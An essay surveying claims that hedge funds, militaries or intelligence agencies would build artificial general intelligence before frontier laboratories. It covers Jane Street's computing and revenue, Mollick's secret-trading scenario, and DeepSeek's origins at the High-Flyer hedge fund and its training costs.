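# Who would build artificial general intelligence first: the claims for hedge funds, militaries and intelligence agencies

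## The claims, where they came from, and what it would mean to win

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, and the choice can decide which organisation counts as having built AGI first. One writer requires only that the system match an ordinary professional at desk work, while another requires it to make discoveries no person has made. Older texts often use "strong AI" to mean about the same thing as AGI, or "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more intelligent than any human.

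The race to AGI is the competition among companies and governments to have artificial general intelligence (AGI) before their rivals do. Its best-known entrants are the frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models of their day. Some writers have proposed other candidates, including trading firms, military organizations and intelligence agencies. The trading firms include hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds that invest for wealthy clients and institutions, and proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money. The military candidates are armed forces and the bodies that pay for military research, above all the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The intelligence agency proposed is usually the National Security Agency (NSA), the American service that intercepts communications and breaks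 codes.

These writers care so much about who gets there first because of an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, that Good first thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998 Good suspected it would lead to "extinction" instead, because he thought international competition would keep anyone from holding the machines back. If Good was right about the explosion, the first organisation to build such a machine may gain a lead that nobody can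 close.

The value of building AGI first depends on how quickly it would improve. Peter (2014), in *Our Final Invention*, a blog review of the book of the same name, thought the book's weakest claim was that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours, which many people who had worked on AGI dismissed as too improbable to deserve much attention. If a system takes years to pass the human level, rivals have time to copy it or catch up, and being first is worth much less. Writers on national security tend to assume that being first would matter more. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay critical of this literature, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that AGI would bring "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". The essay rightly classes such scenarios as speculation, but officials who believe them have a reason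 to want the system first.

### Where the claims came from

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, made the case for finance at the 2011 Singularity Summit, a yearly conference about the prospect of machines smarter than people. He argued that automated trading was a likely place for AGI to emerge because the industry had money and its firms competed on speed.

He was probably not the first to think so. *The Awakening Marketplace*, an undated essay on the website of Tim Tyler, a writer on machine intelligence, describes a "super trader" scenario alongside a "super security" one, in which a government builds AGI first in a secret facility, and a "super librarian" one, in which a search company does. Its newest figures are for 2007, when James Simons, founder of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, earned an estimated $2.8 billion, essentially by having computers play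 the market. The essay bases its case on that money, the broad understanding of the world that good investing requires, and constant competition. In its scenario, though, no single fund builds the first AGI, which instead emerges from the stock market as a whole, a network of human and machine traders in many countries in which the machine share keeps growing.

Barrat added militaries and intelligence agencies to the candidates. According to Berke's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review essay for a US Air Force journal, Barrat asked who would be motivated to build an AI and what those motives would reveal about the goals they would give it. He drew what Berke calls sinister conclusions about Google's secrecy, DARPA's funding aims and the problems that interest defence contractors and foreign governments.

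He seems to have been more specific while promoting the book. Technology Liberation Front (2014), a technology-policy blog introducing a podcast with him, says that Google, IBM and government bodies such as DARPA are all developing AGI "right now". 33rd Square's *James Barrat on Our Final Invention* (2013) makes a weaker claim, that the NSA and the CIA are "probably" using DARPA to create AI for military purposes. According to Coast to Coast AM's *Promise & Perils of AI* (2013), he said on the radio that many companies were working in secret for commercial and military reasons. All three are other people's summaries, and they differ on how sure he was. They also list possible developers without ranking them, so it would be wrong to credit Barrat with predicting that an army or a spy agency would win.

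Barrat's evidence was thin where reviewers could check it. He held that Google must have an AGI project, even though Peter Norvig, a director of research there, denied it. As Peter points out, the only support for this was that Google thought something like AGI desirable, and a company can want a thing it does not yet know how to make. Google then bought DeepMind, a London start-up that aimed to build AGI, in early 2014. So Barrat was right about what Google wanted, and Peter was probably right that it lacked the skill, since it bought a company that was working on the problem. The claims about DARPA and the NSA have the same weakness, because they infer a project from a motive and a large budget.

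Online forums discussed the question in these years, mostly in terms of resources. One writer had no doubt that the NSA, with its billions and its thousands of mathematicians, was likelier to build the first AGI than the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that hoped to design a safe one. Another grouped Google, hedge funds and security agencies together because all of them were already improving every year and accumulating money for researchers, which a start-up without a product could not do. *I know when the Singularity will occur*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that Google would win and named Microsoft and the NSA among the other contenders. It argued that anyone who believed in a singularity around 2030 had to accept that nobody had time left to catch up. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, have since caught up.

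Press articles leaned toward governments. At a 2018 conference in Prague on human-level AI, a panel of technology investors discussed who would pay for it. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* quotes one panelist, Marian Gazdik, as saying that investors fund a project only when they can see its end, and that in AI the end was very far off. The article concluded that the money would probably have to come from a major government. Analytics India Magazine's *Is There An AGI Race Between Nations & Private Tech Companies?* cites the view of Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that governments would have more resources than any private company once they became serious about superhuman machines. It also reports a suggestion from the Foundational Research Institute, a research group concerned with future suffering, that AGI might emerge from military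 robots. Gazdik's premise has not held up, because investors have since put very large sums into AI. xAI alone raised $6 billion in one round in 2024. This private spending does not refute Altman's claim, which applies only once governments become serious.

A more recent list, from the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, leaves out the traders. Koetsier's *Global Superintelligence Arms Race* reports that Goertzel counts four contenders: US government interests, the large US technology companies, China with its technology industry, and open-source communities. Koetsier's companion piece, *AGI*, describes the US government as a front-runner because of its research funding, defence contracts and intelligence infrastructure.

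No author is known to have argued that trading firms, armed forces and intelligence agencies would all beat the companies now in front, and no single person originated the claims. The closest to a joint treatment is an undated video script by Tyler, which considers all of these actors and ranks none of them first. Tyler looked for the "driving problem" behind superintelligence, the task that would attract the money to develop it even if the finished machine was used for something else, as the effort to build a bomb led to nuclear power. His three clues conflict. The money points to governments, search companies and investment managers. The need to build and test quickly favours tasks that run entirely inside a computer, such as the board game Go. But he thought the core of the problem was building a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and that trading stocks is mostly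 a distraction from this.

Tyler thought the NSA was well placed in some respects, but he had trouble imagining it submitting a budget proposal for a superintelligent agent. He found DARPA's projects half-hearted. Because companies had done most of the development in information technology, he ranked search companies first, stock-market traders second and conglomerates third. His ranking is a guess, and he says that little on the subject is certain, but it has held up better than the other early texts.

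### Why the claims looked plausible

From about 2011 to 2014, hardly anyone could name an organisation that said it was building AGI and looked able to do it. In *Stronger*, a 2012 MIT thesis, Craft describes a small community of scientists pursuing strong AI, few of whom agreed on how to build it. A Scientific American review of Barrat's book, also titled *Our Final Invention*, placed the argument about AI's dangers mainly in science fiction and "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts". Barrat's excerpt names two companies, neither of them a giant, as openly pursuing human-like intelligence: Numenta, founded by the inventor of the Palm Pilot, and Vicarious, led by Numenta's former technology chief.

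No one had a proven method either. Numenta was relying on pattern recognition. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg was modelling regions of the cerebral cortex one at a time and looking for ways to link them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil described the neocortex as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers that software could imitate. Berke remarked that researchers in the 1970s had also expected human-level AI in twenty years, and that the predicted date kept moving later.

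When nobody knows how to build AGI, nobody can rank the contenders by progress, so it is natural to rank them by the resources they could put into it. Tyler estimated that researchers with supercomputers had about a ten-year head start on researchers with desktop machines, and he thought intelligence agencies had most of the American government's supercomputing. Investment managers also had enormous computers, as well as cash. By that kind of measure, the NSA and the richest trading firms belonged beside Google, and far ahead of a start-up such as Vicarious. This was a reasonable way to think in 2012, but it didn't account for whether an organisation was trying to build AGI.

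Secrecy also helped the claims. *The Awakening Marketplace* says of government projects that nobody who is free to talk knows how far along they are. That is true, but it would also be true of a secret project that had achieved nothing, or of one that did not exist. Someone already suspicious of the NSA or a hedge fund will take its silence as evidence, while a doubter has no reason to change his mind.

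The list of contenders also depended on the meaning of "AGI research". In one forum discussion, a participant named seventeen organisations that might be doing it, including the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, the defence contractor Palantir, Toyota and the Chinese government. His test was whether an organisation needed AI that could serve a wide range of purposes, and almost any rich organisation with varied problems would pass it, including hedge funds and armies. Another participant was astonished, because he counted only research with AGI as its explicit objective. By that definition the field was small in those years, and most of the people in it worked at universities or start-ups.

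### First to build, first to control, first to profit

Some of the disagreement arises because "getting AGI first" can mean different things. An organisation is first to build AGI if its own staff and machines produce the first one. If a search company's engineers train the system on the company's own computers, as Tyler expected, then the company is first to build, even if DARPA paid for the university research behind it. Much of the military claim blurs the distinction between funding research and building the system. Funding the science doesn't make a state the builder or give it any say over the system.

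An organisation is first to control if it decides what the first AGI does, whoever built it. If the search company's government passed a law putting officials in charge of the system, the company would have built the first AGI but lost control of it. A thief could get partway to control by copying the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Nothing on that scale has happened, but states do use companies' AI for their own purposes. Analytics India Magazine gives the example of Project Maven, in which the US Department of Defense used Google's software to recognise objects in images. Goertzel cares most about this sense of winning, because he thinks the future depends more on who controls AGI and for what purpose than on whether it arrives.

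An organisation is first to profit if it turns AGI into money or power before anyone else, perhaps while hiding it. gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), an AI-generated article, quotes a social media post in which Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, says that the quickest way to make money from a superhuman AI would be in the financial markets. He thinks the first laboratory to have one would therefore keep it quiet for as long as it could, since trading with it "beats charging for API access", that is, selling use of the model to other firms' software. In this remark of a few dozen words, he assumes that a superhuman intelligence would beat the markets "almost by definition".

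Mollick's scenario is nearly the reverse of the hedge-fund claim, though the two are easy to confuse. In his scenario, the laboratory builds the machine and profits from it at the hedge funds' expense. A fund could profit first if it rented the laboratory's model and traded on it before the laboratory did, but it would have had no part in building the model, and the laboratory could switch it off.

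Whoever builds AGI first could also give up much of the benefit. Barrat's excerpt gives the example of the Colossus machines, early electronic computers that British code-breakers used at Bletchley Park in the Second World War. Britain built and controlled the machines and gained a great military advantage from them. After the war, on Barrat's account, Churchill had them broken into pieces no bigger than a fist, and the staff had to keep silent for thirty years. An intelligence agency that built AGI in secret might likewise keep control of it for years and leave most of the money to others. Tyler similarly thought the NSA might keep a superintelligence chained up in its basement for as long as possible.

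### Who leads in late 2026

As of October 2026, the strongest AI models known to the public come from companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No armed force or intelligence agency has shown a general model of its own that rivals theirs. The best-known AI developer to come out of the trading world is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a 2026 statement from people in the industry, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. In it, they say the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, they are also the closest to building a machine that designs better machines, which Tyler took to be the core problem. Someone could still be hiding a stronger system, but anyone who believes this now has to explain how its owner overtook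 several rich companies working openly toward the same goal, which was hardly a difficulty in 2011.

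## The case for hedge funds and trading firms

People who connect AGI with trading make one of three arguments, only one of which involves a trading firm building AGI on purpose. Wissner-Gross expected intelligence to emerge from the network of exchanges and trading programs, without anyone in particular building it. Others think a rich trading firm has the means and a motive to build AGI deliberately. Mollick's argument is about what an AI laboratory would do with an AGI it owned.

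### Could AGI emerge from the exchanges?

Wissner-Gross (2011), in *Trading at the Speed of Light*, a lecture to a scientific society in Washington, argued that the first superhuman AI would most likely come from quantitative finance or quantitative advertising. In quantitative finance, statistical models and computers choose and execute trades. He picked these industries because both pay well for models of human minds. A perfect advertising system could model one person well enough to work out what he wants, and a perfect financial system could model large groups of people well enough to send capital where it would be needed before the demand existed.

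The rest of his argument depends on latency, the delay between an event in the market and the arrival of a trader's response. If two programs spot the same underpriced share, the one whose order arrives first gets it, even if it is only a millionth of a second ahead. Firms therefore spend heavily on very small gains in speed. They put their servers beside the exchange's computers and send messages by microwave.

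Distance complicates this when a trade depends on two exchanges. Suppose they are 6,000 kilometres apart, a distance light crosses in 20 milliseconds. A server beside the first exchange receives news of a price change at the second 20 milliseconds late, and its order takes another 20 to reach the second exchange, for a total of 40. A server halfway between them receives news from either exchange after 10 milliseconds and can send orders to both in 10 more, for a total of 20. In 2009 Wissner-Gross and a colleague calculated the best locations for trading across the largest stock exchanges, and a good site need not be near any of them.

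He thought this competition would draw existing AI programs into finance and then spread computers and fast links around the planet. The resulting system would work faster than human thought and be physically far larger than any brain. In this scenario, nobody is first to build AGI and nobody controls it. That worried him, and he discussed safeguards such as audits of source code, a register of AIs and their human keepers, and a central power to slow or cut an AI's connections.

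The argument explains why the network would become large and fast, but gives little reason to expect it to become intelligent. The best points in its favour are that a brain also consists of simple parts, and that a market already combines scattered information into a price, which no single trader can do. In *The gathering swarm*, a post on a Bank of England blog, Mohammed Gharbawi questions the usual assumption that AGI would arrive as a single, centralised, identifiable system.

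A market does not learn the way a brain does. As an animal learns, the connections between its neurons change in ways that help the whole animal, but nothing adjusts trading programs to make the whole market smarter. Each firm improves its own programs to take money from the others, and it hides its methods from them. The programs exchange little except orders and prices, so a useful discovery in one program mostly stays there. A market also produces only prices, so nobody can ask it to translate a letter or design a bridge.

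Competition on speed also favours simple programs over intelligent ones. Some of Jane Street's strategies have to respond within 100 nanoseconds, or billionths of a second. A processor running at four billion cycles a second completes 400 cycles in that time, far too few to run even a small language model. Trading became much faster, but the general abilities that have appeared since 2011 came from single large neural networks, which engineers trained mostly on text. The advertising half of the prediction has held up slightly better, because Google gets most of its revenue from advertising and is now one of the leading AI developers. But its general models came from its research groups, not from the system that places its ads.

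### Building one on purpose

The argument that a trading firm would build AGI deliberately starts with resources. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) puts Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue at $39.6 billion, a Wall Street record that the firm set with only 3,500 employees. Jane Street trades its own money and has taken no outside capital, so it doesn't have to persuade outside shareholders before spending on research. It records tens of terabytes of market data every day. Firms of this kind also employ many mathematicians and programmers, and they can quickly measure whether an idea made money.

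Hedge funds and trading firms have long competed for AI talent. In 1993 Renaissance Technologies hired Peter Brown and Robert Mercer from IBM, where they had worked on speech recognition and machine translation. Their group at IBM treated both as problems of probability. To recognise speech, for example, a program must find the most likely words given a noisy recording and the words that came before. Predicting a price from noisy market data is a similar problem, and Brown and Mercer did it well enough that they later ran the firm together.

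Their careers show that the skills transfer, but give little support to the claim that a fund would build AGI. Both had helped to develop early statistical language models before they left to spend decades on trading, and other organisations built today's leading language models. Renaissance keeps its methods secret, so outsiders can't rule out that it built something more general, but there is no public sign that it did.

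The best-known recent version of the argument comes from Ron Minsky, who co-heads technology at Jane Street. According to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*, he called trading "AGI complete" because it means working out what things are worth, and all the world's problems can affect the answer. To value an airline, for example, a trader may need a view on oil, on wars in places that produce it, and on whether people will still want to fly for business. The phrase adapts a term from computer science, where a problem is "complete" for a class of problems if it belongs to that class and a method for solving it could be converted into a method for solving all the others. If trading is AGI-complete, a machine that fully solved it could do everything else that an AGI can do.

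Perfect trading does seem to require AGI, but no firm needs to trade perfectly. AI researchers used to say much the same of translation, because some sentences make sense only to a reader who understands the world. Translation programs became useful without AGI, since a mostly correct translation is still useful. Similarly, Jane Street became the top earner on Wall Street with models that nobody calls general. Many other jobs, including running a law firm or a ministry, are also AGI-complete in this sense, so the label alone is no reason to expect trading firms to build AGI first.

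The case for trading firms depends on whether each step toward general intelligence would pay for itself in trading profits, and there is some evidence that it might. According to Blockworks, firms competed on speed in the mid-2000s, once their programs had become about equally good at spotting patterns. In the 2010s they looked for unusual data, such as satellite counts of the cars in a shop's car park, and Blockworks says they now compete on ideas again. Anirban Sen of Reuters reported in May 2026 that strategies which hold positions for several minutes to days had lifted Jane Street's results. A program with minutes to decide can use a much larger model, and news matters more over days. If profits keep moving in this direction, trading firms will have a growing reason to want machines that understand the world.

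### What trading firms train in 2026

More is public about Jane Street than about its rivals. In Young Cho, who helps lead the firm's machine-learning research, said in *Finding Signal in the Noise*, a March 2025 episode of its podcast Signals and Threads, that it had high-end GPUs numbering in the "mid thousands". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of the arithmetic for neural networks. Minsky added that five years earlier the firm hadn't known what a GPU was.

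Jane Street has bought many more GPUs since. *A look inside our newest data center* describes one of the firm's new halls in Texas, which holds 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks. The firm refitted the building for liquid cooling and connected the equipment with about 8,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who toured the hall, was surprised that racks filling a small part of the space could use all the power from the site's grid connection.

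Jane Street also rents computing power for AI. In April 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave (2026) announced that Jane Street had committed about $6 billion to use its service. The deal covers several sites and includes Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of hardware. Jane Street bought $1 billion of CoreWeave's shares at the same time. In the announcement a CoreWeave sales executive said that Jane Street "operates like a frontier lab", though he had a commercial interest in praising a large customer. The contract is large for a trading firm, but The Next Web's *Jane Street commits $6 billion to CoreWeave* (2026) lists a CoreWeave contract with Meta worth $35 billion.

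Jane Street describes a narrower purpose in the announcement. The firm says the computing supports research on financial markets, which means training large models on "massive volumes of noisy data" and refining them continuously. Minsky says the models are there to "predict a fair value for a thing". Blockworks calls them large language models, but on the podcast Cho and Minsky describe a mixture of models used to predict prices. Deep neural networks look for patterns in streaming market data, language models extract useful facts from text, and other models do the same with images or maps.

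Minsky said on the podcast that Jane Street produces the models it trades with, but that its work on assistants for programming and other office tasks is often about making good use of what vendors offer. A firm trying to build AGI first would probably develop its general AI itself and get more of its specialised models from outside.

Hudson River Trading, a rival that also builds its own models, trains them in a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain. According to Blockworks, firms like these build their own models because even the best systems from OpenAI and Anthropic can't turn years of financial data into a good two-minute forecast. That would explain why trading firms need so many GPUs, but it is also a reason to expect their models to be specialised.

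The strongest reply is that a trading firm can change what it trains. A GPU that trains a price model can also train a language model, and many of the same engineers could do either job. The hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek, which shows that money and skills from trading can produce a general AI developer. What a firm trains today is therefore weak evidence of what it could train, though it is better evidence of what its owners want now. There is no public sign that Jane Street or Hudson River Trading has decided to develop general AI.

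### Can prices teach a machine to think?

If a firm did try to build AGI, its most distinctive asset would be its market data, which is poor material for learning general intelligence. Cho compares learning from it to training a language model on data in which each useful unit is mixed with 99 units of "garbage", and nobody knows in advance which unit is useful.

Suppose a model's daily forecasts for a share have a correlation of 0.01 with the price changes that follow, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The model then accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in those changes. To be reasonably sure that the result isn't luck, a researcher might want it to be three standard errors from zero, which takes about (3 ÷ 0.01)², or 90,000, independent observations. One share has about 250 trading days a year, so she would need roughly 360 years of data.

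Trading firms get around this by forecasting thousands of prices over short periods, which gives them far more observations. They can also use a tiny advantage millions of times, so a firm can get very rich from a model that explains almost nothing about why prices move. Their profits are therefore a poor guide to how well their models explain the market.

The instant feedback is also less useful than it looks, because the result of one trade is very weak evidence of whether the reasoning behind it was good. A program that writes software gets much clearer feedback when its code passes or fails a test. The problem is worst for rare events, where general understanding would help most. A firm may see one global pandemic in decades, and Minsky says people have to work out how to adjust the model after a single example.

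Markets also change in response to the people who study them. When traders find a pattern, they trade on it, and their trading removes it. Minsky's term for this is "anti-inductive", meaning that past regularities actively disappear. Handwritten sevens look much the same from one decade to the next, whereas financial crises seem to Cho to happen about once a year. A model that learns from prices has to keep relearning, and some of what it learned becomes useless.

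There is still a reasonable case for trading firms. Minsky says the firm can make use of scale in more and more places, and both he and Cho want to apply what the models learn in one market to markets with less data. Learning from such difficult material may also produce methods that work elsewhere, and Cho is interested in how the firm's lessons carry over to language models. A trading firm could also train on text and code, as a laboratory does, but then its market data would no longer give it an advantage, and it would be one more rich company entering the race late.

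The time limits also rule out some models that predict well but run too slowly. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading says that large language models are good at predicting prices one minute ahead but "not fast enough to monetize it", because the minute is almost over by the time the model has an answer. Much of his job is finding what he calls the Pareto frontier, the set of models that can't predict any better without becoming slower, or run faster without predicting worse. Cho says researchers at Jane Street increasingly start with the limits of the hardware and then look for the best model that fits within them.

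This objection applies mainly to the fastest trades. Firms can run simple programs where nanoseconds matter and large models where they have minutes or days, which is roughly what Jane Street does. Blockworks expects the CoreWeave computing to go mostly into trades that last at least a minute. So the time limits don't stop a trading firm from building a slow and powerful model, but some of its staff have to work on making models smaller and faster, when a laboratory could have the same people make them more capable.

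### Trading on an AGI in secret

Mollick's argument avoids most of these difficulties because it assumes an AGI that already exists and didn't have to learn to think from prices. Speed is a large part of trading's appeal in the post that gentic.news quotes. A business has to find customers and persuade them to pay, whereas a trader with a better forecast can make money the same day. Secrecy matters because the advantage would shrink if rivals knew about the AGI and built their own.

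The weakest step in his argument is the claim that a superhuman AI would beat the markets almost by definition. An AI that is better than us at everything would presumably be better at trading, but it couldn't predict price movements that are truly random. How much money it could make depends on how predictable prices are, which nobody knows.

In *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?*, the Yale economist Robert Shiller discusses the extreme case, in which computers have become so good that every price is correct. He recalls a paradox from Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. Markets become efficient only because clever people look for mistakes in prices, but those people would stop looking if there were no mistakes left to profit from. Some mistakes must therefore remain to pay for the search. Shiller himself thought real markets were nowhere near perfect, because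 stories and crazy theories drive them. If he is right, Mollick's trader would have plenty of mistakes to exploit, but could know what a share is worth and still lose money if other people's crazy theories pushed the price further away.

The trader's own orders would also move prices against it. Cho gives the example of a pension fund that has to buy a very large amount of an index fund. A market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, sells it some shares, but the buyer keeps coming back. The market maker doesn't know who is buying or how much more they want, so it worries that it has missed something and becomes more cautious. The pension fund then gets a worse price, even though it has no special information.

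As a rule of thumb, an ordinary large order moves the price approximately in proportion to the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves it about twice as far. If a trader always chooses the most profitable order size under this rule, and its forecasts improve so that it expects twice the gain on each share, it can trade four times as much and make eight times the profit. Mollick could fairly say that this favours an AGI, since profit rises faster than forecast quality. But profit per trade still has a ceiling, and the rule probably fails for orders much larger than the ones traders have measured. It also assumes that the traders on the other side don't change their behaviour.

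In practice they would change it. People who take Mollick's scenario seriously sometimes add that traders would be the first outsiders to notice an AGI, and Cho's example suggests how. Market makers already watch for customers who seem better informed than the market makers themselves, because trading with such customers loses them money. They would soon suspect a well-informed opponent, but would find it much harder to tell that it was an AGI, since a rival with a good new model or an inside source would look similar.

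### Trade or sell?

Mollick thinks trading on an AGI would make more money than selling access to it. Nobody can test this directly, but one can compare the most successful trading firm with a laboratory that sells access openly. Sen reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Jane Street had $16.1 billion in trading revenue and $10.3 billion in profit in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual trading revenue would be about $64 billion. In August 2026, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July.

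The legally required prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale roughly supports that figure. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives $16.29 billion for the first six. That leaves about $16.7 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of about $67 billion.

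| | Jane Street | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Best recent quarter with a reported or derived figure | $16.1 billion (January to March 2026) | about $16.7 billion (July to September 2026) |
| The same, times four | about $64 billion | about $67 billion |
| Profit or loss | $10.3 billion profit in the first quarter | $0.7 billion operating loss in the first half |
| Main source of the money | trading gains, including gains on investments | customers who pay for use of its models |

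Revenue gives no clear advantage to trading. Anthropic, which sells access to its models, brings in about as much as Jane Street did in the quarter when it broke Wall Street's record. Revenue from selling access can also grow quickly, as Anthropic's was only $4.59 billion for the whole of 2025. But trading is more profitable. Jane Street kept about 64 cents of every dollar of revenue in that quarter, while Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of the year. If an AGI could trade as well as Jane Street does, at a similar cost, its owner would have more left over than Anthropic has now.

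Matching Jane Street in secret would be very hard, though. The firm has spent 25 years building its pricing tools, and it trades directly on more than 200 venues. A newcomer would also need capital. Hudson River Trading ended the first quarter with roughly $20 billion, according to the trade publication Hedgeweek. A trader starting with that much would need a return of 325 per cent to make $65 billion in a year. That is nearly twice what JPMorgan made from trading in 2025, and it would come at the expense of firms that watch closely for this kind of opponent.

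An open seller can also raise money on what it has built. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise around $59 billion before costs at the midpoint. A laboratory that hid its best machine could not ask the public to fund it. But selling also lets rivals study the product. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include other laboratories that train their models on the output of Anthropic's. An owner who feared copying might accept a lower income to keep its system secret.

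The comparison has serious limits. The two revenue figures measure different things, because Jane Street's is what remains after its trading losses, while Anthropic's is what customers pay before the company covers its costs. The figures also overlap, because Jane Street owns part of Anthropic and counts gains on its investments as trading revenue. According to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025), investments in private companies and funds added about $830 million to that revenue in the third quarter of 2025, mostly from Anthropic.

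One quarter's results are also a poor guide to a year's. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month* reports that the firm lost about $15 billion in July 2026. Part of the loss came from its stake in Situational Awareness, the AI-focused hedge fund that Aschenbrenner founded. The fund's bets on AI had gone wrong and its lenders were demanding more collateral. Jane Street's revenue for the year so far was still above $40 billion, more than in all of 2025, so the estimate of $64 billion may turn out to be close. But a business with losses that large is a risky source of funding for an AI project, which has to pay for computing every month.

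Neither company has an AGI, which is the largest gap in this comparison. A superhuman trader might do far better than Jane Street, and a laboratory selling a superhuman model might do far better than Anthropic. The figures don't show which would grow more, but they do show that selling access already earns far too much for an owner to give it up lightly. The owner might be able to do both by selling an older model to the public while trading on the new one.

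## DeepSeek, the frontier laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund

DeepSeek is the strongest evidence for the claim that a hedge fund would build AGI first. Its stated goal is AGI, and its money, its first chips and some of its first staff came from High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund. How strongly it supports the claim depends on how much trading contributed to its success.

### From trading to general AI

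Liang Wenfeng studied AI at Zhejiang University and tried to apply it in several fields before succeeding in finance. He founded High-Flyer in 2015, and by 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan, or roughly $15 billion. In his first public interview, with Lily Yu in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said the firm had gradually gone from 100 GPUs in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. Most went into Firefly II, a supercomputer that cost High-Flyer 1 billion yuan. By one count Yu cites, at most five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs. High-Flyer was lucky to buy when it did, because Firefly II used Nvidia's A100 chips, and the US government barred their export to China in October 2022.

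Liang told Yu that "just a few cards would be enough" for trading alone, and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He was probably understating how many a trading firm can use, since Jane Street now has many thousands of GPUs. But people who knew him at the time also thought he wanted the chips for something other than trading. According to Fortune (2025), one of his business partners told the Financial Times that Liang talked about a 10,000-chip cluster "to train his own models" and that nobody took him seriously.

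In May 2023 High-Flyer announced DeepSeek as a separate company. Yu asked whether it would train a model for finance, and Liang said it would pursue AGI, starting with language models. He had talked to venture capitalists, but they wanted products soon and a way to sell their stakes, so he doubted they would fund a company that put research first. High-Flyer provided the money and lent some of its staff.

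DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. It built R1 by training V3 to reason at length before answering, largely through trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts R1's reasoning on par with that of o1, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and use it for free. A week after the release, technology shares fell around the world.

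### The $5.6 million training run

Much of the alarm was about the apparent cost of training V3, which was about $5.6 million, compared with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for OpenAI's older GPT-4. DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million figure in its own paper, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by multiplying computing time by an assumed price.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one GPU running for one hour:

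- main training: 14.8 × 180,000 = 2,664,000 GPU-hours
- training on longer documents: 119,000
- final training as an assistant: 5,000
- total: 2,788,000 GPU-hours, which at an assumed rent of $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million

The paper states that this figure covers only the final training of V3, and leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries, and because it is based on a rental price, it doesn't show what the chips cost to buy. Firefly II alone cost more than 25 times as much, although High-Flyer could use it for years and for many projects. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a later interview with Liang, the chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 GPUs of the H800's generation. If he was right, the V3 run used about one in 24 of them.

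The GPU-hours themselves are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from general formulas that a model like V3 should need about 2.5 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours, about 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better.

Most of that difference probably comes from V3's design as a "mixture of experts", a network with many parts, only a few of which process each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or learned numbers, but uses only 37 billion of them per token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also about 11 times as many as V3. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text.

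Creating a laboratory like DeepSeek required at least a large supercomputer and years of research, which only a few of the richest hedge funds could have paid for out of curiosity. If it had cost $5.6 million, almost any hedge fund could have done it.

### Where DeepSeek stands in late 2026

DeepSeek previewed V4, its fourth generation of models, in April 2026 and announced the general release of the larger version, V4-Pro, in August (DeepSeek, 2026). A month later it began phasing out V4-Pro in favour of V4.1-Flash, which it described as better and cheaper, with a V4.1-Pro to follow (DeepSeek, 2026). Franzen (2026) reports that early outside tests of V4.1-Flash showed good value for money but no clear lead in intelligence.

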